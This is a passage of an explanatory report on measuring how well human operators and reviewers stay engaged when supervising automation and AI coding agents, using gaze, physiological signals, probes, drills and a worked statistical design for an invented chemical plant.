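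De Winter and colleagues used a paper form that differed from the recommended SAGAT procedure in ways that probably lowered the form's scores. In its defense, they correctly point out that researchers often use SAGAT with simple tasks and simple questions, such as where the aircraft or cars were.

SAGAT questions cover what the job requires, but these students had no reason to remember a pointer's position after checking it. The pointer moved at random, and its position had no further meaning. The students had practised for only 20 seconds with a single dial, whereas SAGAT protocols call for three to five practice runs. No question tested understanding (level 2). One question asked which dial they would respond to next, and they answered correctly 17.1% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing.

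Participants averaged 57.7% on the pointer positions, where guessing would give 50%. Corrected for guessing, they knew about 15% of the positions, or six of the 42. Scores this close to chance can't separate people well. If the questions were all equally hard, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 8.6. The test's reliability was therefore only about 1 − 7.6²/8.6², or 0.2, far below the usual minimum of 0.7. Even if what the test measured completely determined performance, the correlation between test scores and performance could hardly exceed 0.46.

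Allowing for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.20 to roughly 0.4, still well below the figure for gaze. The experiment is good evidence that people can monitor dials without remembering them, but weak evidence against a well-designed freeze probe in a real control room, where valve positions are meaningful and change slowly. De Winter and colleagues expect people to score higher on a meaningful task, such as operating a nuclear power plant.

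### A coding agent with hidden defects

In the second experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people supervised an AI coding agent while smart glasses recorded their gaze, a watch recorded their heart and breathing, and software logged their typing and cursor movements. Each person used the agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed an automatic check, and one with an error that the check missed (a silent defect). The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

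In one task, the program was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant could expose this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have given a total of zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate varied widely by task, from 9 of 12 for the refunds to 1 of 12 for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes into one booking. It also rose with skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced ones. People who regularly delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

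### Confidence and thoroughness

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the defect. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Seeing their first-round results before the second round did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

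The students with the six dials, by contrast, were rightly unsure of their answers. They rated their confidence at only 4 out of 10 because they could tell that they had forgotten the pointers. The programmers had a plausible program, a passed check and no sign that they had missed something.

A better display can widen the gap between how confident people feel and how accurate they are. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Judging the interface by users' confidence would have overestimated its effect on accuracy.

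Asking people how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was more useful. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their thoroughness an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally called themselves thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others. As with other self-ratings, the outcome may also have influenced the ratings.

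### Where the checking broke down

The researchers also classified what participants did in each task, using their messages to the agent, the tests they ran and their edits. This shows how far the checking got before it failed:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required automatic check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
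| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.

An assessor who looked only for extra checking would have approved 65 of the 71 reviews, but fewer than half of those ended with the defect fixed. The largest drop-off came at the next step, because many participants reran the supplied example or told the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, so more time or tests would not necessarily have helped them.

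Participants improved in the second round without checking more often. They aimed their checks better and understood the results better. They had just seen how their first three programs did, and one said this made him suspect "a trap in the questions". The first-round success rate of 28% is therefore probably a better guide than the second-round 51% to how these people would supervise an agent in ordinary work.

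### Time, typing, gaze and heartbeat

Time on task was one of the clearest signals. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But participants who found a defect then had to fix it and test the program again, so the extra five minutes include work done after the discovery. The difference therefore doesn't show that an assessor could have predicted the outcome from review time.

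Review times also can't be compared between tasks. Participants spent the least time on the refund task, 6.1 minutes on average, and caught the most defects there. They spent 8.7 minutes on the class-booking task and caught almost none. A minimum time based on all six tasks would have flagged many good reviews of the refund task and passed many bad reviews of the class-booking task.

When participants fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 42% when they missed it. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. Participants may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, though the logs aren't enough to confirm that. Software that estimates review time by counting only the minutes with typing or scrolling may therefore discard the most useful part of a review.

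Gaze was not a reliable marker. Across all the tasks, participants who fixed a defect made fewer fixations per minute than those who missed it (147 against 167) and smaller eye movements. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the one they fixed, so the overall difference seems to come from differences between people. A threshold based on the group's figures could therefore give a reviewer a worse score on the defect she fixed than on the one she missed.

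Heart and breathing measures from the watch did not differ between fixed and missed defects, or between correct and faulty programs. Arousal fell gradually over the session, probably because people got used to the laboratory. The researchers averaged these measures over whole tasks, which could have hidden a brief reaction to something odd in the code. The smart glasses also measured pulse, but that signal was too noisy to use.

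### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly makes people check more carefully and that a single success undoes the effect.

Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed between the two groups, although the difference in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The explanation also fits the other results poorly. Participants caught about two-fifths of the silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, detection should return to about that level instead of falling to 9%. The correct task may have made people complacent, or the low figure may be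 mostly chance. The researchers call the finding suggestive, and it is too weak to justify, for example, planting a visible error every few tasks to keep reviewers alert.

### Why gaze did well with dials and poorly with code

One explanation is that monitoring dials takes little more than looking, while finding a defect in code requires understanding it. Someone who sees a pointer cross a line knows enough to press a key. In the class-booking task, the defect was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", and a programmer could look straight at it without noticing the error. This explanation fits the beginners' low success rate and the five tasks in which participants failed to recognise evidence they had produced themselves.

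But the two experiments also used very different gaze measures. De Winter and colleagues recorded whether people looked at the right dial at the right moment. *Looks Fine to Me* used general rates, such as fixations per minute, and did not report whether participants had looked at the faulty line. De Winter and colleagues had warned against using eye movements without their context, because frequent eye movements may indicate awareness on a busy road but distraction on an empty one. If De Winter and colleagues had counted only fixations per minute, gaze might have been a poor measure in the dial experiment too.

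Other studies give some support to both explanations. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. This suggests that gaze can be informative in code review if the analyst knows where the fault is. In their own experiment, Khojah and colleagues had 32 software practitioners review human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The label made them look at the code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but the researchers did not score whether they found more faults.

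A short paper by Lopez (2025), *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, reports contrary evidence. It compared where 30 students looked while searching for errors in three programs. Their gaze maps looked much the same whether or not they answered correctly, although a statistical test found differences for two of the three programs. Some students may have looked near the faulty line and still chosen the wrong one.

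Cockpit instruments take more understanding to monitor than dials but less than code. A pilot has to know how a reading should be changing to notice that it has frozen. Brams, Hooge and colleagues (2018), in *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, showed 24 pilots and 26 non-pilots short cockpit videos in which an instrument sometimes froze. The pilots caught more of the failures. Their looks at each instrument were shorter, but they moved between instruments more and looked at the relevant ones more often. Gaze was therefore informative in a task that required some understanding, but longer looks did not indicate better monitoring. The pilots also knew far more about flying, so their eye movements may have resulted from that knowledge rather than caused their better performance.

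The need for understanding probably explains part of the difference between the two main experiments, but finding out how much would require the same kind of gaze measure in both tasks. A study of code review could record whether each person looked at the faulty line, for how long, and whether they then reported the fault. If many people looked at the line but missed the fault, the limit would be their understanding. If most of those who missed it had never looked at the line, the problem would be the general gaze measures.

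### Brain, heart and skin signals

Like gaze, physiological signals don't require the operator to stop and answer questions. The most direct comparison comes from Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) They fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor during a 24-minute aircraft simulation:

- an eye tracker;
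- electrodes on the scalp that record the brain's electrical activity, known as EEG;
- a device that shines infrared light into the head to measure oxygen in the brain's blood, known as fNIRS;
- sensors for heartbeat, breathing and sweating.

The simulation froze 12 times for 18 yes-or-no questions, six at each level of situation awareness. The researchers built statistical models to predict scores on these questions from the sensor data, and tested the models on data not used to build them. They measured success with Q², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average score for everyone.

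| Sensors and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six, one model per sensor, predictions combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Eye tracking only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracking and EEG, predictions combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Used alone, eye tracking and EEG each predicted awareness significantly better than heartbeat, breathing, sweating or fNIRS. This makes sense because heartbeat and sweating mainly reflect arousal or effort. An operator's heart may race because she understands a fault or because it confuses her. *Looks Fine to Me* used only heart and breathing measures, so its negative result doesn't rule out a role for brain signals.

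The figures for understanding (level 2) range from 0.00 to 0.29 with the same six sensors, depending only on how the researchers combined them. Even the better results may be too high, because the researchers averaged each awareness score over three neighbouring freezes and used data from the same people to build and test the models. A model could therefore be tested on a score based partly on the same answers as the scores it was trained on. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants*, which also used 31 people in Colorado, describes how hard it is to predict awareness for someone whose data the model has never seen. A plant might have to put each operator through a series of freeze probes before it could use the sensors to learn much about her awareness.

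Smith and colleagues say that their predictions may not yet be useful in real operations. They also predicted answers to questions, not the detection of faults, and the choice of what to compare the signals with matters a great deal in this kind of research. In *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 30 people and found that eye movements and brain activity differed between those with higher and lower awareness. But they grouped participants by how they rated their own awareness. Such ratings largely track confidence, so the sensors may have detected who felt sure of themselves. Xiao and colleagues treat the signals only as candidates for further testing.

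Two other experiments compared eye measures with how quickly people responded. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, people in a driving simulator did one of two non-driving tasks while the car drove itself. The task affected their pupil size and eye movements, but did not significantly affect a combined gaze score or how quickly they took over. A change in an eye measure therefore doesn't by itself show that a driver has become less able to respond.

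Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, used eye measures from before each event, which is closer to what an assessor needs. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change it made followed a rule. They waited 8 to 92 seconds for each change and responded more slowly after longer waits. Eye measures from the four seconds before a change, such as fixations, blinks and how wide the eyes were open, predicted response speed better than chance.

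People looked around less both after a long wait and late in the session, but other eye measures differed between the two. If this holds up, a monitor might be able to tell an operator who has stopped paying attention because nothing is happening from one who is tired. The study had only twelve participants, all in their twenties and early thirties, which is too few to establish that. The researchers also left out the roughly 10% of changes that got no response, so the results don't show whether the eye measures could have predicted a miss.

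## Building an assessment from several signals

None of the signals covered so far is accurate enough to use alone, so a practical assessment has to combine several. Suppose the chemical plant wants to assess its reactor console operators. Five operators take turns staffing the console around the clock, splitting the year's 730 twelve-hour shifts equally. A shift supervisor in the next room can also run the reactor. All the figures for this plant are invented.

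### What the operator must notice, and by when

The assessor starts by listing the faults the automation can't handle. For each fault, the plant's engineers estimate how long the process takes to get from the first visible sign to a safety limit. They then subtract the time an operator needs to diagnose and correct the fault, which leaves the time she has to notice it.

| Fault | First visible sign | From sign to safety limit | To diagnose and act | Left for noticing |
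|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat exchanger clogs | Cooling valve passes 75% at a steady temperature | 190 min | 30 min | 160 min |
| Temperature sensor sticks | Reading stops fluctuating | 45 min | 25 min | 20 min |
| Cooling pump stops | Alarm sounds | 12 min | 10 min | 2 min |
| Too much feed enters the reactor | Flow reading rises | 10 min | 20 min | None |

No operator could pass a test on the last fault, because she needs a manager's approval to cut the feed and so takes twenty minutes to act. The plant has to change that rule before it assesses anyone. The pump failure sets off an alarm, so it mainly tests whether the operator can take over. The clogged exchanger and the stuck sensor set off no alarm, so she will catch them only if she is following the process.

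The times for diagnosis and action should come from ordinary operators in a simulator, because designers tend to be optimistic. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) is a standard for calculating, validating and tracking such time limits. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) presents a method, developed for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for checking whether a team in the chemical industry could deal with each of a range of scenarios in time.

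### Choosing the signals

Gaze records and activity logs cover every shift, while questions and drills reveal more but only on the day of the test. The plant therefore uses the records and logs to decide when to look more closely at an operator, and the questions and drills to judge whether the operator can do the job.

| Signal | What it shows | Does it interrupt work? | Cost | What it takes to game it |
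|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Whether she looked at a reading | No | Cameras, calibration and a list of what matters; little per shift after that | A habitual scan, unless the score depends on changes in the process |
| Response and review times | That someone responded, or had too little time to do the work | Prompts do, briefly; logs don't | Almost nothing | Habit alone |
| Probes | What she perceives, understands and expects at that moment | Yes, for a few minutes | New questions, and a second qualified person if the plant is running | Knowing the questions or the time in advance |
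| Drills | Whether she notices, decides and takes over | Yes, for hours | High: simulator, evaluators and staff time | Advance notice, hand-picked participants or lenient grading |
| Planted faults | Her hit rate in real work, for faults of that kind | Slightly | Low per fault once the software exists | Recognising planted items, or flagging everything if nobody counts false alarms |

For this console, the plant chooses a gaze tracker that compares what the operator has looked at with what has changed. The plant also logs actions she takes without a prompt, such as opening the valve's trend display. When the tracker flags a problem, the supervisor takes over the console and asks her six questions, which she answers facing away from the displays. He does the same on one randomly chosen shift in ten. Twice a year she has a simulator session in which a fault appears after hours of quiet.

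The plant inserts deliberate faults only in work that a colleague checks before it affects the process, such as a draft recipe for the next batch, and never in the live reactor. It keeps the acknowledgement button, but only to detect an operator who has collapsed.

### Recording a baseline and setting thresholds

Before any result has consequences, the plant records fifteen weeks of normal work, including nights and weekends. That is 210 shifts, enough to estimate to within about five percentage points the share of shifts that the tracker flags.

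The software counts how often the operator leaves an important reading unchecked for longer than a set limit. The limit comes from the table of faults and is 20 minutes for the temperature. The plant then sets each operator's threshold at the count she exceeds in only 10% of the shifts when other evidence, such as good answers to random questions, suggests she was engaged. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 10% and allows for differences in how people move their eyes.

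An operator who has never watched the valve will have a very low personal baseline, so the plant also needs a minimum that applies to everyone. Because each operator works only 42 shifts in the fifteen weeks, her threshold depends on about four of them. The plant should recalculate it as more data comes in and start a new baseline after any major change to the displays.

The hit rate is harder to establish because nobody knows on which ordinary shifts operators were disengaged. The plant can give operators a distracting task in the simulator and see how often the tracker flags them. This test will probably overestimate the hit rate, because such obvious distraction is easy to detect.

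### How much a follow-up test adds

Suppose operators are disengaged on 10% of shifts, and the gaze alarm has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Suppose also that 80% of disengaged operators and 15% of engaged ones fail the six questions. Roughly these rates would result from a pass mark of five if engaged operators got 88% of answers right and disengaged ones 58%. In 1,000 shifts, the results would be:

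| | Disengaged shifts | Engaged shifts | Share that are disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Gaze alarm | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Gaze alarm and failed questions | 64 | 13.5 | 83% |

Fewer than half of the gaze alarms are right, but when an operator also fails the questions, the chance that she is disengaged rises to about 83%. Requiring both signals misses 36 of the 100 disengaged shifts, 20 because the tracker raised no alarm and 16 because the operator passed the questions. Treating either signal alone as a warning would instead catch 96 of the 100, but it would also flag about 212 engaged shifts, and somebody would have to ask questions on every shift.

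These percentages depend heavily on how common disengagement is. If operators were disengaged on only 2% of shifts, the operator would actually be disengaged in 14% of gaze alarms and in 47% of cases where the operator failed both checks.

### When both checks make the same mistake

The 83% figure assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that an engaged operator who sets off the gaze alarm is no more likely than other engaged operators to fail the questions. This is often untrue. If the plant's list of important readings includes one that good operators sensibly ignore, an engaged operator will set off the alarm by not looking at it and lose marks for not knowing its value.

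If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of engaged operators who fail each check, the share who fail both is

*f*₁*f*₂ + *c*,

where *c* is the covariance, which is zero if the errors are independent. Here *f*₁*f*₂ is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Since no more operators can fail both checks than fail the gaze check alone, *c* can't exceed 0.10 − 0.015 = 0.085. The same formula applies to disengaged operators, for whom *c* can't exceed 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16.

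| Covariance in both groups | Disengaged, fail both (of 100) | Engaged, fail both (of 900) | Share that are disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 64 | 13.5 | 83% |
| A quarter of the maximum | 68 | 33 | 68% |
| Half of the maximum | 72 | 52 | 58% |
| Maximum | 80 | 90 | 47% |

At maximum dependence, everyone who sets off the alarm also fails the questions, so the questions add nothing. The halfway case is plausible, since the medical statistics paper *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses it to represent moderate dependence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports that requiring two positive tests usually makes a positive result more trustworthy, but that strong correlation between the tests can prevent this.

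The best way to reduce the problem is to choose checks that work differently. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that two tests can reasonably be assumed independent only if they rely on different biology. At the console, it is better to ask the operator where the temperature is heading than to ask about a number the tracker has already shown she hasn't looked at. A different person should also write the questions, without using the tracker's list.

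The random questions also let the plant find out how many lapses the tracker misses, which it couldn't do if the supervisor asked questions only after an alarm. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates are generally biased when the result of a first test determines who takes a second and the analysis ignores this.

### What follows a failure, and who decides

Before the first test, the plant should write down what will happen when an operator fails. If she fails both checks, the supervisor keeps the console while they review the state of the plant together, and he finds a replacement if she is tired. He records the conditions, such as the hour and the number of alarms that night. There is no penalty at this stage, and an operator who asks for relief because she is tired should never be worse off than one who keeps quiet.

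One double failure is weak evidence about an operator. Even with independent errors, someone who was engaged on all 146 of her shifts in a year would have an 89% chance of at least one. Three double failures in a quarter is a better trigger for further testing, because her chance of that would be about 2%, compared with about 54% for someone who is disengaged on 10% of shifts. After three, the plant would give the operator an extra simulator session. If she failed it, she would retrain and work alongside a colleague until she passed a new version of the test.

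The supervisor has to ask the questions during a shift because he is the one who can take over the console, but a computer should choose the questions and score the answers. Someone from another site should run the simulator sessions and look after the question bank. The production manager should do neither, because an operator who fails leaves a gap in his rota.

### Missile crews who wanted perfect scores

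When a score affects people's pay or careers, they have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers who controlled nuclear missiles took three written tests a month. The pass mark was 90%, but leaders sometimes based promotions on the scores alone, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Officers felt they needed 100% every time, and some shared answers by phone.

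The U.S. Air Force traced the cheating back as far as November 2011. Investigators discovered it only because they found test material on officers' phones while looking into alleged drug use. A review of 88 officers' cases substantiated the allegations against 79, some of whom had not cheated but had known about it and not reported it. The general in charge said none of them had needed the answers to pass.

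The test results gave little sign of the cheating. After the scandal broke, 472 officers from across the missile force retook the exam and 95.6% passed, in line with past averages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. The comparison is imperfect because most of these officers were not implicated and all of them had good reason to prepare. Even so, an inspector who had watched only the pass rate would probably have missed the cheating. Average scores were also a poor guide. They were among the lowest of the year during the summer when dozens of officers allegedly cheated, as the Associated Press reported in Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating*, although the Air Force pointed out that the tests differed from month to month.

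The Air Force then stopped recording scores and kept only pass or fail, so a 100% no longer had an advantage over a 90%. It also planned to put more weight on observing crews at work. But simulator performance would now count for more in promotions, according to Michigan Public's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014). Simulator performance measures the job better than a written test does, though it may now attract the same pressure.

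Rewards for productivity can also undermine engagement. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting an AI system's outputs quickly instead of examining them. If the chemical plant pays a bonus for uninterrupted production, an operator who cuts the feed on a reasonable suspicion loses money if the suspicion is wrong.

### Making the scores harder to game

Unannounced tests work only if operators can't predict the next one. If everyone gets exactly one surprise visit per quarter, an operator who has had hers can relax until the next quarter. A computer can avoid this by giving every shift the same chance of a visit, regardless of when the last one took place. With a chance of one in 60 per shift, the plant would average 12 visits a year. But each operator would have about a 9% chance of getting no visits in a year, and in more than one year in three,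 at least one of the five operators would get none. The computer can raise the chance for people who have waited a long time, as long as it never falls to zero for anyone else.

Rotating the test content makes leaked answers less useful. Officers at Malmstrom could send answers to a whole group in one text message, which would have been pointless if each recipient had faced different questions. Having outsiders run the test also helps because local managers usually want good results, as the leaks at Y-12 showed.

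The plant should also compare its scores with how soon operators notice real upsets. Serious upsets are too rare for this, but the console might have forty small ones a year, such as a drifting sensor or a partly blocked filter. If operators with good scores don't notice these sooner than operators with poor scores, the scores are not measuring engagement. The comparison should leave out any upset that began just after the supervisor asked questions, because his visit would have made the operator more alert.

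### How an inspector can recognise a weak programme

A long run of perfect test scores suggests either that the answers have leaked or that the questions are too easy to tell good operators from poor ones. An operator who takes three 30-question tests a month answers 1,080 questions a year. If she had a 99% chance of getting each one right, her chance of a perfect year would be about one in 50,000. If she had a 99.9% chance on each question, it would be about one in three.

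Response times that hardly vary are also suspicious, because people don't respond at the same speed every time, even to a simple prompt. If every reply took between 2.0 and 2.1 seconds, the log may not be recording a person's responses at all. An inspector should look for the innocent explanation before accusing anyone:

| What the records contain | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
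|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores for months | Very easy questions | Results on new questions from an outsider |
| Nearly identical response times | Software that rounds times or fills in a default | The original log |
| Tests only on day shifts | Evaluators who work office hours | Results from tests at night |
| A sudden drop in alarms | New displays or software | Who changed the threshold, and why |
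| A failed test and a pass an hour later | A technical fault in the first test | Whether the retest had new questions |
| Good scores but slow responses to real upsets | Unusually difficult upsets | How other operators handle the same upsets in the simulator |

If half of all shifts are at night and the tests fall at random, the chance that ten tests in a row fall on day shifts is about one in a thousand. The inspector can also compare the number of recorded failures with the number the plant's assumptions imply. With the rates in the worked example, the console should produce about 124 gaze alarms and 57 double failures a year. If the records show only two double failures, the operators may be much better than the plant assumed, but the supervisor may also not be asking the questions, or failures may be going unrecorded.

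### Privacy and the ban on inferring emotions

Tracking an operator's gaze with a camera all night is intrusive, and some uses of such a camera are illegal in the European Union. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or heartbeat, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

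The ban does not cover detecting fatigue. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* classify fatigue as a physical state, like pain, and give the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the same reading, which comes from a recital of the act. The ban does not cover plain eye tracking either. For example, the Commission permits exam software that tracks where students look, unless it also detects emotions such as anxiety.

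The European Commission says that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, and employers may not measure boredom. It makes an exception for employers when a lack of concentration would create a specific danger, such as when someone works with dangerous chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data for anything else, including judging the employee's performance.

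That exception probably covers the reactor console but not a desk where someone reviews loan applications, because the Commission limits safety reasons to the protection of life and health. The plant would still have to show that it needs the system and that nothing less intrusive would work. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and data-protection law and national employment rules may be stricter.

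The plant can avoid much of this difficulty by having the software record only which display the operator looked at and when, without estimating her mood or interest. It should consult the operators' representatives, tell the operators what it records, delete the video at once and keep the gaze records only as long as it needs them. Questions and drills don't use biometric data, so they are a safer basis for judging competence. Counting double failures against an individual is less clearly safe, because the count depends partly on gaze. The European Commission lists AI tools for managing workers among high-risk uses, so a tracker that feeds into personnel decisions may have to meet the requirements for such uses when they take effect in December 2027.

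### When the job is the problem

Suppose that in one year the five operators fail 4 of 36 random checks by day and 13 of 36 by night, and that all five do worse at night. If night shifts were no harder, the chance of all five doing worse on them would be only about 3%. Retraining the operator with the lowest score would be a mistake, because the pattern suggests that the problem is the night shift rather than her.

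The details can show what to change. If failures become more common after the eighth hour, the shifts are probably too long. If they follow bursts of alarms and telephone calls, the operator has too much to do, and if they follow uneventful hours, she may have too little. If everyone gets the same question wrong, the answer is probably hard to find on the display.

Training can help an operator interpret information better and act more skilfully, but only the organisation can give her timely information, the authority to act and a feasible action to take. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes make individual overseers scapegoats for failures.

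Brabazon and Conlin produced their method because chemical sites were shrinking their operating teams, which raised concern about workload, fatigue and the control of emergencies. A site that fails their assessment may be able to solve the problem with better controls, alarms or automatic shutdown systems instead of hiring more people. At the invented plant, an alarm that sounded when the cooling valve passed 75% while the temperature was steady would probably help more than retraining.
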